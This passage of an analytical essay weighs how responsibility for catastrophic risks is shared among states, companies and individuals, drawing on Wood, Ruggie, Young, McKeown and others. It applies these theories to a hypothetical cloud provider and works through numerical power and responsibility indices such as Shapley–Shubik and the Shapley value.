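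Jonas adds a duty to find out what one's actions will do. People can't fully meet this duty because their power to act has outgrown their ability to predict the results, so he recommends restraint where they don't know the consequences. The duty makes ignorance a much weaker excuse for someone using a powerful new technology today than it was for the mill owner.

Jonas wants a long-range responsibility "coextensive with the range of our power". That phrase describes what people are responsible for and how far into the future, but not how the responsibility is divided among them. Jonas is concerned with what humanity does collectively, and he addresses his new rule to public policy more than to private conduct. Rosół (2020), in *The Notion of Power in Hans Jonas' Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, takes a later passage to mean that responsibility grows in proportion to power, but Jonas claims there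 only that responsibility now extends to the biosphere and the survival of mankind. Jonas also distinguishes three degrees of power, though not of responsibility: power over nature, a technological power that has escaped its users' control, and the power to bring it back under control. His argument supports the view that people today have duties to the distant future that people in 1700 did not have. Showing that a president has more of these duties than a voter would require the further premise that differences in power between people matter in the same way as differences in power between centuries.

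Robert Goodin (1985) argues in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* that the special duties of parents, doctors and friends come from the vulnerability of the people who depend on them. The usual explanation is that they took these duties on voluntarily. On Goodin's view, a parent has to feed a child because the child depends on the parent. If he is right, people also have duties to many strangers, because far more people are vulnerable to their choices than have received promises from them. In an exchange with Goodin (1986), *Defending the Welfare State*, the political scientist Jeffrey Obler denied that duties to needy strangers have the same source as duties to family.

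*The Vulnerability Principle* quotes Goodin's claim that agents have special responsibilities "to the extent that" others are vulnerable to their choices, which means that duty comes in degrees. In the essay's example, an airline passenger stops breathing. A nurse, or anyone else who knows how to resuscitate him, has a stronger duty to help than a philosopher who doesn't. This is true even though none of them caused the emergency, because people can be vulnerable to neglect as well as to attack.

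How strong an agent's duty is seems to depend on how much is at stake and how easily someone else could take the agent's place. A sick passenger on a plane depends completely on a nurse if she is the only one aboard, but much less on any one nurse if there are ten. A military officer who alone could recognise a false missile warning would have an enormous duty during his shift, even if he had very little money.

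Even so, Goodin's degrees of responsibility are not shares of a total. Suppose a missile can be launched only if two officers turn their keys. Either could save the target city by refusing, and each has a full duty to do so. Goodin's principle is therefore better for deciding whose failure would matter most than for dividing a cost among several parties. It could also apply to power over other agents, such as a retailer's power over its suppliers, though someone else then makes the final choice.

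### When the harm is only a risk

Climate change is already doing damage, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic may never happen, which is a problem for the contribution principle. Page explains that holding an agent responsible for an outcome normally requires a harm, a victim and a way to link the two, and that raising the risk to no identifiable person is not enough. On that view, nuclear-armed states owe nothing for a nuclear war until it happens, by which time it would be too late. The principle therefore has to count contributions to expected harm instead.

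Payment afterwards also fails as a deterrent. Suppose a laboratory with $10 million in assets plans an experiment that has a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic, and that the pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the laboratory can lose only what it has, so its expected payment is $10,000, a millionth of the expected harm. The threat of a lawsuit would give it almost no financial reason to be careful, and none if the pandemic would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

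One could make the laboratory pay in advance for exposing people to risk. Page counts such payments among the costs of climate change, alongside payments for past injustice. They might help people who are alive now, but they would do nothing for later generations who never came to exist because of a catastrophe. Caney argues against leaving the costs of climate change to future people, even though they will probably be richer and the capacity principle might seem to assign the costs to them. Waiting would cost more, he argues, and it is wrong to knowingly let people suffer a wrong while planning to compensate them later. His objection applies here too, and whoever creates a risk of catastrophe therefore owes prevention first.

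Some philosophers go further and argue that imposing a risk can be a wrong in itself. If a man spins the cylinder of a loaded revolver, points it at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger, he has wronged her even if the gun doesn't fire. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) defends a right not to be exposed by others to risks of relevant harm, while also trying to respect the rights of people who create risks. If this right exists, nuclear-armed states may already be wronging people in countries that never agreed to the danger.

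Nearly everything people do creates some risk for others. Driving to work slightly endangers pedestrians along the way, and no driver asks for their consent. If every such risk violated rights, almost nothing would be permissible. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to count only risks above some threshold as violations. The other is to let people impose risks as long as they compensate those whose rights they infringe. Holm finds practical problems with both, and thinks this objection to a right against risk imposition seems fatal unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

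Nobody can be compensated for extinction, so everything depends on the threshold, which has to reflect the number of people at risk as well as the probability. A one in a million chance of killing one pedestrian is probably acceptable, but the same chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Shue's conditions for acting on an uncertain danger, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, could help set the threshold. The possible loss must be massive, people must understand well how it would come about, the conditions for it must be building up, and prevention must not cost too much. When all these conditions hold, Shue thinks people should urgently make the disaster less likely, even if nobody can estimate its probability. With advanced AI, much of the argument would be about whether anyone understands well enough how the disaster would happen.

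Driving also differs from keeping nuclear weapons in that its risks are mutual. Most pedestrians use the roads themselves or buy goods that travel on them, so each accepts a small risk from others and imposes a similar one. A country without nuclear weapons bears a risk from those that have them but imposes no similar risk in return. A nuclear-armed government could reply that deterrence lowers the risk for everyone by making war less likely. If so, it would impose no extra risk overall, but other countries have had no say in whether to trust its judgment.

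This also suggests an answer to Page's question of why contribution should come first. If creating the risk is already a wrong, the agents who create it have to end or reduce the risk before anyone asks a wealthy bystander for money.

### One easy case and one hard one

The United States should do a great deal about climate change under any of the three principles, because it is rich and has a long history of heavy emissions. Page roughly estimates what countries gained from industrialisation by the value of their buildings, machines and other produced assets. In 1994 these were worth about $62,000 per person in North America, against a world median of $12,000. The principles overlap because developed countries, in Page's view, are able to pay largely as a result of growing rich on fossil fuels. The climate treaties' principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" can rest on both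 contribution and capacity for the same reason.

Ireland's responsibility for preventing nuclear war is harder to settle. It has no nuclear weapons and belongs to no nuclear alliance, so it owes little or nothing on the contribution principle. The benefit principle gives no clear answer. If deterrence kept the peace in Europe, Ireland was protected without contributing to it, but otherwise Ireland was exposed to the danger and gained nothing. On the capacity principle, Ireland owes a good deal because it is rich. It can't take other countries' missiles off alert, but it could pay for emergency food stocks or for research into growing food with little sunlight.

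Under a version of Caney's hybrid, the nuclear-armed states would first pay to reduce the danger they create. Ireland would then help with costs a poor nuclear-armed state such as Pakistan could not meet without pushing its people below a decent standard of living. Caney's Remainder excludes costs that a rich contributor refuses to pay. If Russia could afford to make its arsenal safer and chose not to, the hybrid would not determine whether Ireland should help pay.

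## Deciding whether influence over others creates a duty

Ireland could also try to get Russia to pay for its own safety measures. Ireland's votes at the United Nations and in the European Union give it a little leverage, though far less than the American president has. Philosophers disagree about whether leverage alone creates a duty to use it, or an agent must also have some connection to the harm. The same disagreement arose during the drafting of the main international standards on companies' responsibilities.

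### Making others do their part

In a 2014 article on climate change, Caney adopted O'Neill's distinction between first-order and second-order responsibilities and argued that agents with the power to make others carry out their first-order responsibilities have a duty to use it. Governments have the most obvious power of this kind. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include subsidising clean energy and designing cities so that people can walk or cycle. Individuals have less power, but Elizabeth Cripps argues that they have "promotional duties" to try to bring about collective action, for instance by running for election, signing petitions or donating to environmental organisations. Caney adds in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* (2016) that what an agent should do when others fail to comply depends on the opportunities and obstacles she faces.

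Caney's claim covers only the power to make others do what they already ought to do, so nobody has a second-order duty unless someone else has a first-order one. If a coal company ought to close a mine and its bank could persuade it to, the bank has a duty to try, but not a duty to make its borrowers support every good cause. The means presumably have to be permissible as well. A hacker who could close the mine by disabling its pumps also has power over the company, but few people would say he has a duty to use it.

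Governments are often too weak to make others comply with their rules. *Agents of Justice* (O'Neill, 2001) considers reasons for and against treating states as the primary agents of justice, and stresses what other agents can contribute when states are weak. In a country with hardly any safety inspectors, a large mining company might be the only body able to make its contractors follow the rules. *Third Party Duty of Justice* (Hattori, 2023) objects that accounts such as O'Neill's neglect the motives, reasoning and integrity of the individual who has to act. It proposes that the best complement to these accounts is obligations that come with people's roles. On this view, a diplomat would have a duty to speak up partly because it is her job, not only because the other government might listen.

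The negative second-order duty, not to obstruct others, is easier to defend. Anyone can meet it by holding back, so nobody can claim to lack the power, and it usually requires little sacrifice. Deciding what counts as obstruction is harder. The Encyclopedia's examples of organisations that have undermined climate policy include some labour organisations as well as fossil fuel companies. Suppose a miners' union opposes a bill to close coal mines because it offers nothing to miners who lose their jobs. The union is slowing climate policy down, but arguing openly for a fairer bill is ordinary politics. If the union paid for advertisements denying that the climate is warming, it would breach the duty however unfair the bill was.

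### Ruggie's objection

Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, describes a long dispute over whether companies have duties like those Caney describes. In 2000 the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary scheme, asked member companies to follow ten principles "within their sphere of influence". People often drew this sphere as a set of circles, with the workplace in the middle, then suppliers, the market and local communities, and government at the edge. A 2003 UN draft went much further and would have obliged companies to protect and promote human rights within their spheres, with duties of the same general type as those of states. The UN Human Rights Commission received it coldly, noting that it had not asked for the draft. The UN then appointed John Ruggie, a professor and the main drafter of the Global Compact, to clarify what companies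 owed.

Meanwhile the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies, was writing a guide to social responsibility, ISO 26000. The near-final draft of 2009 stated that influence over others can create responsibility and that greater influence generally means greater responsibility. Ruggie wrote to the drafters that November to object.

Ruggie thought that "influence" confused impact with leverage. A company has an impact when its own activities or relationships cause harm, whereas it has leverage over others who are causing harm or could prevent it. He held that impact creates responsibility but leverage alone does not. Basing responsibility on leverage alone would assume that "can" implies "ought", and would make companies answerable for harms to which they had contributed nothing. (Philosophers commonly accept the reverse, that nobody has a duty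 to do the impossible.)

Wood agrees that leverage alone does not create a duty. If it did, he points out, a prosperous Canadian company with no operations, suppliers, shareholders or customers in Cambodia would have to help Cambodian children simply because it could. A rule based on size would also misplace duties, since a small company in a dangerous trade might have to do less than a large one whose business harms hardly anyone. Tom Sorell, whom Wood cites, adds that under such a rule a huge company could lose its human rights duties by getting into financial trouble.

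Caney's claim avoids some of these results, because a company with no business in Cambodia is unlikely to have much power over whoever is failing those children. But the claim would still apply to a company that had such power by accident, and Ruggie would ask why that accident should create a duty.

Ruggie also thought that the rule would invite manipulation. A large, profitable company in a small, poor country might have to take on more and more of the government's work, although nobody had elected it, and the government would have less reason to build up its own services. Companies could manipulate the rule too. A retailer might split its orders among hundreds of suppliers so that it had little influence over any of them, and then say it could do nothing about their factories. Wood suspects that Ruggie overstates the danger, but accepts the underlying point.

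### Wood's four conditions

Wood's reply starts with cases of rescue. Like the nurse on the plane, a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond has a duty to help, but only if the danger is urgent, she is present and able to swim, and helping requires little sacrifice. Someone who cannot swim has no duty to jump in, so ability can help create a duty when the other conditions hold.

Few of the problems companies face are as urgent as a drowning. Wood argues that a duty of rescue has such strict conditions because it can fall on a total stranger. If the duty fell only on agents with an existing tie to the situation, the other conditions could be looser. He proposes four conditions for a duty of this kind.

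The company must have a morally significant connection to the situation. The connection can be a relationship with the victims or with those harming them, or a close link between the threatened interest and what the company makes. A glue manufacturer has some responsibility for children who sniff its glue, even if it has never dealt with them. A Norwegian oil company working in Nigeria has no duty to protest when a court in a different Nigerian state, where it does no business, sentences a woman to death in a case unrelated to oil.

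The company must also be able to make an appreciable contribution to solving the problem over a foreseeable period, with help if necessary. It need not be able to solve the problem alone. Wood discusses a case in which the customers in a bar watched a rape and did nothing. Even if no single customer could have stopped it, each had a duty to try to get the others to act.

The cost must be acceptable, which usually means modest. A company with a closer connection or a better chance of success should accept a higher cost. Finally, there must be a substantial threat to a human right, though not necessarily an immediate threat to life.

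When all four conditions hold, the company owes a reasonable effort, and how much effort depends on how strongly each condition holds. It doesn't have to guarantee the result, because the other party makes the final choice. Wood thinks the duty also covers doing good. A food company might therefore owe some effort to persuade its government to build up emergency stocks.

Wood admits that the line between no duty and some duty is vague and that where exactly it falls is often arbitrary. This matters little when the effort is a phone call, but a good deal when a company has to decide whether to drop its largest customer, since two honest boards could apply the conditions and reach opposite decisions.

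Wood wrote about human rights abuses, but his conditions carry over easily to a global catastrophe, which would violate the right to life on an enormous scale. That scale makes it less clear that the first condition, a connection, is necessary. If billions of people could die, perhaps everyone has a duty of rescue, whether or not they have a connection. But a duty of rescue also requires an immediate danger and, on some accounts, a rescuer who will almost certainly succeed. If there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years, and a company could reduce it very slightly by putting pressure on a supplier, doing so would hardly be a rescue. Wood's looser conditions, including the connection, are therefore the relevant ones in such a case.

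A false missile warning that a leader is about to act on is much more like the drowning child. Anyone who could reach the leader and explain the mistake should do so, even if they have never been involved with nuclear weapons. Ruggie is therefore right about most cases of leverage, but ability can be enough to create a duty when the danger is immediate and the effort small. In other cases, a connection to the danger helps determine who has to act and how much they should be willing to give up.

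### What the standards kept

After Ruggie's letter, the leaders of the ISO working group rewrote the main passages on influence in consultation with his team. Under the final text of 2010, an organisation's duty to use its influence over another party depends on how far their relationship contributes to the harm. Being able to influence the other party is not always enough to create that duty.

The drafters kept part of the old idea. A passage on labour practices still links a high level of influence to "a high level of responsibility to exercise that influence". Other passages recommend that organisations reduce greenhouse gas emissions by others within their sphere of influence. Wood (2011) describes the guide as ambivalent on whether leverage alone should create responsibility. The guide is much clearer about the negative duty not to use misinformation, threats or bribes to influence public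 decisions, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

Ruggie's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, divide companies' duties into three cases. A company that causes a harm must stop or prevent it. A company that contributes to a harm must stop contributing and use its leverage to reduce what remains as far as possible. A company that has not contributed to a harm, but whose operations, products or services are directly linked to it through a business relationship, should use whatever leverage it has. If it has none, it should look for ways to gain some, for example by working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account how severe the abuse is, how important the relationship is to the company, and whether leaving would make things worse for the victims.

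Wood thinks the third case modestly supports his view. He argues that the company has contributed nothing, so its duty must come from its ability to influence others. Ruggie could reply that the duty comes from the direct link, and that leverage is only a way of carrying it out. The instruction to gain leverage supports this reading, because even a company with no leverage has a duty to seek it. The instruction also makes the rule harder to evade, since a retailer that spread its orders thinly to avoid having influence would still have to combine with other buyers to regain it.

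The Guiding Principles do not define a direct link. Wood worries that a strict reading would exclude a supplier's supplier, as well as relationships that are political or cultural rather than commercial. A loose reading would link nearly every company to nearly every harm.

### Taking part in an unjust structure

Young also required a tie, but one that covers many more people. In her last book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother of two who works in a shopping mall and is about to become homeless because her landlord is selling the building and she cannot find another home she can afford. Nobody has wronged her individually. Landlords, employers, planners and other tenants have mostly followed accepted rules, but together they have produced a housing market in which people like Sandy can easily become homeless. Young argues that, as with sweatshops, everyone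 who takes part shares a duty to change the structure.

Four factors then help each participant decide what to do. An agent's power is her influence over the processes that produce the injustice. Privilege matters because people who benefit from the structure can usually change their behaviour more easily. People with an interest in changing the structure, above all its victims, should take part too, because they know most about the harm and which remedies would work. Collective ability comes from belonging to existing organisations, such as unions or churches. In the late 1990s, for example, American students who opposed sweatshops pressured their universities, which had more influence over clothing manufacturers than individual shoppers did.

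Young leaves people a lot of discretion about how to meet this duty. Gunnemyr compares it to a parent's duty to see that her children learn to swim, which she can carry out in various ways and at various times.

Power therefore affects what people should do, but not whether they have a duty. Young agrees with Ruggie that ability alone does not create a duty. But the connection she requires is so loose that in the clothing industry it includes almost everyone who buys clothes, whereas Ruggie wanted to limit what companies have to answer for.

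Gunnemyr argues that taking part in an unjust structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a duty to change it. He imagines a community of scientists who have lived for years without contact with the global economy. They have invented something that would greatly improve conditions in clothing factories, with little burden on themselves or anyone else. They have no part in the industry, but it would be strange if they had no duty to share the invention. Similarly, people who campaign against the trade in rhino horn generally don't buy any, and Young's model cannot explain why they feel responsible for ending it.

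McKeown had suggested broadening the required connection, so that taking part in the world economy creates a duty to change every unjust structure within it. This would cover the activists, though not the scientists. It would also make someone who buys bread at a supermarket responsible for ending slavery in Thai brothels. Gunnemyr finds this much less plausible than Young's claim about people who buy clothes.

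Gunnemyr also sees a tension in Young's theory. All four of her factors concern what an agent is able to do, so ability largely determines how someone should act but has no bearing on whether she has to act at all. This seems less of a problem than he suggests, and a weaker objection than the one about the scientists, because many duties work this way. Only a child's parents have a duty to pay for her upbringing, but how much they should spend depends on what they have.

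Gunnemyr argues that participating in a structure is not sufficient for a duty to change it, because victims can participate too. Teenage girls whose parents have sold them to a brothel take part, in Young's sense, in the structure that enslaves them. If they are locked up and risk serious injury by resisting, it is absurd to say they have a duty to change it. Young could answer that her model doesn't blame anyone, but she does allow people to criticise those who fail to act, and he thinks criticising the girls would be no better than blaming them.

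He suggests two amendments. People have no duty to act if they lack a reasonable opportunity to do so, and other duties can outweigh this one. A factory worker who could safely join a union, but whose children would go hungry if she lost her job, has a duty to join, but her duty to feed her children is stronger. Both amendments are useful for catastrophic risks. A taxpayer in a dictatorship helps pay for its missiles, but she hardly has a duty to protest if protesting would put her in prison.

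### Blaming the powerful

Young wanted people to take responsibility for the future without arguing about guilt. McKeown thinks this is too lenient on powerful agents. In her chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, 2024), she distinguishes three types of structural injustice. It is pure if nobody intends it, could foresee it or could put it right. It is avoidable if powerful agents could foresee it and put it right, but don't. It is deliberate if powerful agents keep it going because they benefit from it.

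Young treated Sandy's situation as roughly the pure type. McKeown argues that it is avoidable, using Matthew Desmond's research on evictions. In American housing courts, about 90% of landlords have a lawyer and 90% of tenants don't. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86% of cases between 2005 and 2008, so the government has at least one remedy that works and could fund more of it. McKeown's example of deliberate injustice is sweatshop labour, because multinational clothing companies want cheap labour and lobby to keep it cheap. She argues that powerful agents bear moral responsibility for both avoidable and deliberate injustice, and may deserve blame. She doubts that any structural injustice is pure. Climate change is a possible case, since ending it may require a different economic system, but even there she thinks some companies and states might be blameworthy.

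McKeown also draws on Thomas Wartenberg's work to explain where such power comes from. A teacher has power over her students because universities and employers rely on her grades, and she would lose most of it if they stopped. A landlord's power to evict likewise depends on courts and police. People who cannot influence a powerful agent directly can therefore try to influence the agents who support it, or form a group of their own, such as a union. This gives them more places to look for leverage, because a supplier or an investor may have considerable power over a company without having any say in its decisions.

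In *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?*, Bufacchi (2024) admires McKeown's book on the subject but thinks she needs to say more about intention. He cites Michael Bratman, who distinguishes what people intend from what they do intentionally. Someone who foresees a side effect and goes ahead anyway brings it about intentionally, even if she never wanted it. A clothing company certainly intends to pay low wages, but it may only foresee, rather than intend, that its workers will remain poor. The border between avoidable and deliberate injustice is therefore uncertain.

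Bufacchi's deeper worry is that deliberate structural injustice starts to look like ordinary wrongdoing, because powerful agents intend the harm. Philosophers began to talk about structural injustice because some harms seemed to have no culprit. Jude Browne, who edited the volume with McKeown, similarly suggests that structural injustice is by definition impossible to trace to anyone at fault.

McKeown could reply that the clothing company can keep wages low only because laws, police forces and competitors help it, and that this dependence makes the injustice structural. The choice of label makes little difference to who has which duties, because on McKeown's account an agent that could foresee and prevent the harm is morally responsible even if the injustice is merely avoidable. Bufacchi's point about intention bears more on how much blame the agent deserves than on whether it should act.

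His last objection matters more for measuring leverage. He thinks McKeown moves too quickly from power to domination, and he warns that people can get what they want without being powerful. In an example he takes from Keith Dowding, six of the nine judges on the US Supreme Court are conservative. As a group they win every ideological case, but each has only one vote, just like each liberal judge. Someone who looked only at the results would overestimate what any one of them could do. Similarly, an oil company that likes a new energy law may have lobbied for it successfully, or may simply have wanted what most legislators wanted anyway.

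Marin (2024), in *Structural Responsibility*, argues that the whole debate underrates people who are not powerful in McKeown's sense, because everyone's position in a structure gives them some means of changing it. Her main example is the "wages for housework" campaign, whose organisers argued that employers depend on women's unpaid work feeding and looking after workers. If these women treat housework as work and demand a wage for it, they disrupt the system from a position that nobody else occupies. Marin doesn't endorse the campaign's politics, but she uses it to illustrate her claim that people's positions give them responsibilities. She criticises Young for picturing action against injustice as public persuasion, which anyone could do from anywhere. But the students who opposed sweatshops persuaded people partly because the public saw them as respectable and well informed.

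Whether such an act succeeds depends on how other people interpret it. In her chapter of Browne and McKeown's volume, Marin discusses Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus. Most white Southerners saw only someone breaking a rule. Parks's refusal led to change because another public saw it as a demand for equality and came together to support it.

Marin is surely right that a list of powerful agents leaves out a good deal of power. An engineer at a frontier developer can refuse to sign off a safety test that she knows her team has skipped, which no minister can do. But the company can probably replace her quickly, so her refusal may achieve little unless colleagues join her. Marin accepts this, since she says people exercise such power jointly. She also does not deny that people in different positions have different responsibilities. McKeown can therefore accept most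 of Marin's argument and still blame the company's directors more than the engineer.

### A cloud provider and its customer

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the choice between these theories. A cloud provider rents thousands of computer chips to a start-up, which uses them to train an AI model. Halfway through training, tests show that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The start-up intends to finish the model and publish it for anyone to download. An employee of the start-up warns the provider, whose contract allows it to suspend the service. The start-up accounts for 3% of the provider's revenue and would need about two months to move to a competitor.

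All four of Wood's conditions hold. The provider has a contract with the start-up, and the start-up is using its chips to create the danger. Suspending the service would delay the model by two months, and perhaps by much longer if the provider warned its competitors. The cost to the provider is modest, and the threat is extremely serious. The provider should demand that the start-up make the model safe, and suspend the service if it refuses.

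The Guiding Principles might be stricter. Before the warning, the provider was at most directly linked to the danger. If it keeps supplying the chips afterwards, it is arguably contributing to it. It would then have to stop, and a reasonable effort to persuade the start-up would not be enough.

On Young's model, the provider takes part in an industry that rewards companies for releasing models quickly, and it shares with chip makers, investors, other providers and users a duty to change this. Three of her factors suggest that it should do a lot, because it has power over its customers, makes money from the present arrangements and could work through an industry association. The fourth, interest, applies most to the people the virus might kill, but they are scattered across the world and most have never heard of the start-up. The provider might therefore campaign for a rule requiring every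 cloud company to check large training runs.

That would be worth doing, but a new rule could take years, and the start-up needs only a few more weeks. Young lets participants decide how to meet their duty, so the provider could claim to be meeting it while still renting out the chips. She could reply that her model was never meant to replace ordinary blame, and that a provider which knowingly supplies a dangerous project is at fault. This seems right, but it means we need another theory alongside her model for the most urgent part of the case.

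The verdicts differ more for agents further from the start-up.

| Agent | Wood's conditions | Young's model |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider | A strong duty to press the start-up and, if that fails, to cut it off | A large part in the shared duty to change how the industry works |
| A rival provider with no contract with the start-up | A weaker duty, mainly to refuse the start-up if it asks for chips | Much the same duty as the first provider, if it is equally powerful |
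| A design studio that rents one server from the provider | Probably none, since its connection is slight and it can do very little | A small part in the shared duty, perhaps by joining other customers in a complaint |
| The founder's old professor, who has no part in the industry | A duty to telephone the founder, who still trusts her | None, unless living in a modern economy counts as taking part |

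Wood's conclusion about the professor is more plausible than Young's. A telephone call would take her almost no effort and might prevent a disaster. Gunnemyr would reach the same conclusion as Wood because the professor is able to help. Young's model handles the case of the rival provider better. If the first provider cuts the start-up off and the rival takes it on, the suspension only delays the start-up. A rule shared by both companies would prevent this, and Young's model gives them a reason to work for one before the next case arises.

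Now suppose that the start-up accounts for 60% of the provider's revenue, so losing it would mean bankruptcy. Wood says the acceptable cost can rise when the connection is close and success is likely, as they are here. But he generally expects companies to act only at modest cost, so the provider could argue that it owes only a stern letter, which cannot be right when millions of people could die. Wood says that a more serious threat makes the responsibility stronger, but for catastrophic risks one would have to add explicitly that it also raises the cost an agent should accept.

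The provider might also lobby against a law requiring checks on large training runs. If it spread false claims about the law, it would breach the negative duty not to obstruct, whatever its customers were doing. McKeown would also judge it more harshly than a provider that merely failed to act, because working to preserve a dangerous market for profit would make it responsible for a deliberate injustice rather than an avoidable one.

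Finally, suppose the provider had written its contracts so that it could never suspend a customer for safety reasons. Under Wood's conditions, its duty would be weaker because it could do less, so it would benefit from having given up that power. The Guiding Principles handle this case better, because they would require the provider to ask the start-up for a right to suspend the service, look for other companies willing to add pressure, and consider ending the relationship if both attempts failed.

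## Working out the shares in numbers

Wood's conditions imply that the cloud provider owes more than the design studio that rents one of its servers, but not how much more. Computer scientists and game theorists have devised measures that give numbers. These don't all measure the same thing, so an agent can score 1 on one measure and nearly 0 on another.

### How close an act came to being decisive

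In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern compare the responsibility of people who brought about an outcome together. They find the smallest number of other people, k, who would have had to act differently for a given person's act to become decisive. That person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if the act was not a cause. This measure gives each voter some responsibility when a candidate wins an election 11–0. If they asked only whether the outcome would have happened without a given person's act, nobody's vote would count as a cause, because any one voter could have switched sides without changing the winner.

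In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have had to switch, making it 6–5, before one more switch could change the winner. So k is 5, and each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, k is 0 for each of the six winning voters, so each scores 1. The five who voted for the loser score 0.

The scores need not add up to 1, so they are no use for dividing a bill. They total about 1.8 in the first election and 6 in the second, and Halpern points out in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that they don't behave like probabilities. In the poisoned lake case, where any two of the three doses were enough, each person scores 1/2. The two officers with launch keys each score 1 if both turn them, which fits the earlier conclusion that each had a full duty to refuse.

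Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to find weak points in a system. If a component scores 1 for keeping the system safe, its failure alone would cause an accident. If three sensors can each expose a false missile warning and all three are working, each scores 1/3, and the system stays safe if any two fail.

The formula assigns too little blame when many parties contribute to a harm. If fifty companies sell a terrorist the same ingredient and one sale would have been enough, each company scores only 1/50. By contrast, American injury law often holds that a defendant's responsibility isn't reduced because another wrongdoer also caused the injury, a principle Chockler and Halpern quote. A victim can sometimes recover the whole loss from whichever wrongdoer has money.

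The formula also ignores how much each person did. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can hold only 999 pounds, so it collapses. Most people would probably hold the first person more responsible, but the two score the same. (Chockler and Halpern put both scores at 1/2. By their own definition they should be 1, since the porch would have stood without either load.)

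### Voting power on the Security Council

Dividing something into shares requires scores that add up to a whole. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed an index with this property for voting bodies in 1954. In their model, supporters of a proposal join one at a time, in random order, until there are enough of them to pass it. The last member needed is pivotal. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the chance of being pivotal when all orders are equally likely, as *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) explains. Every order has exactly one pivotal member, so the indices add up to 1.

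The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members and ten elected ones. A resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it except on procedural matters. An elected member is therefore pivotal only if all five permanent members and exactly three elected ones have joined the coalition before it, as *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026) also finds.

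The chance that a particular elected member comes ninth is 1/15. The eight members before it could be any of 3,003 groups drawn from the other fourteen. Only 84 of those groups contain all five permanent members, because there are 84 ways to choose the remaining three from the other nine elected members. Its index is therefore 1/15 × 84/3,003, or about 0.0019. The ten elected members together have about 0.019. The five permanent members divide the other 0.981 equally, so each has about 0.196, roughly 105 times an elected member's share.

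Other indices give very different ratios. The Banzhaf index counts the winning groups that would lose if a given member left. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) gives counts of 848 for each permanent member and 84 for each elected one. The Deegan–Packel index counts only winning groups that need every member to win, and divides the credit for each group equally among its members. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, compares all three indices and observes that critics of a voting rule could choose one that makes power look concentrated, and its supporters could choose another.

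| Index | Permanent member | Elected member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.196 | 0.0019 | 105 to 1 |
| Banzhaf (number of groups) | 848 | 84 | 10 to 1 |
| Deegan–Packel | 0.111 | 0.044 | 2.5 to 1 |

Abe measures how concentrated power is across the whole council by adding up the squares of the members' Deegan–Packel indices. The sum is about 0.081, slightly above the 0.067 for fifteen equal members. With Shapley–Shubik indices it is about 0.193, close to the 0.2 that would result if the five permanent members shared all the power equally. Abe derives the Deegan–Packel version from four axioms, and the Shapley–Shubik version satisfies three of them. Whether the council looks almost equal or almost entirely controlled by five states can therefore depend on whether one accepts the fourth axiom, a technical rule about averaging.

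It is hard to say which index is right. Shapley and Shubik called their story about voters arriving in order "just a convenient conceptual device", according to *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015), which finds no justification for giving the pivotal voter all the credit. All three indices also treat every combination of members as possible. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) recalculates Shapley–Shubik indices after ruling out groups whose members would refuse to work together, for example in the lower house of Bosnia and Herzegovina. It finds that voting power can shift considerably.

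The indices also leave out most of what makes a state powerful. France has the same index as the United States, though it has far less money and far fewer warheads. An elected member that is good at persuading others scores no higher than one that never speaks. India has nuclear weapons but scores zero in years when it has no seat. The calculation also treats a permanent member's abstention as a veto, though in practice an abstention doesn't block a resolution.

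The indices also don't measure how much the council can do. Abe notes that a committee of nine that needs all nine votes distributes power as equally as one that needs five, but has a much harder time approving anything. If both committees were responsible for ordering emergency food, every member would have an index of 1/9, but the committee that needs all nine votes might let people starve.

### Dividing a reduction in risk

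The Shapley value, which Shapley introduced in 1953, applies the same idea to results that vary in size. In an imaginary example, three agents could make an engineered epidemic less likely. A is a government that could inspect laboratories, B is a company that could screen orders for synthetic DNA, and C is an institute that could maintain a list of dangerous sequences. Without any safeguards, the risk is 15% over twenty years.

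A alone would remove 4 percentage points of that risk and B alone would remove 1. C alone would remove none, because a list does nothing unless somebody checks against it. A and B together would remove 7, A and C would remove 5, and B and C would remove 2. All three would remove 9.

To find the Shapley value, we record how much each agent adds when they join in each of the six possible orders. In the order B, A, C, for example, B removes 1 point, A adds 6, bringing the total to 7, and C adds the last 2.

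| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The averages are the agents' shares, and they add up to the full 9 points. Although C can achieve nothing alone, it gets a share of 1 point because its list makes the other safeguards work better.

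A's share differs from the amount of protection that would be lost if A dropped out. Without A, B and C would still remove 2 points, so 7 would be lost. Without B, the loss would be 4 points, and without C it would be 2. These losses are a better guide than the shares for judging whose failure would matter most, but they add up to 13 points, and there are only 9 to divide.

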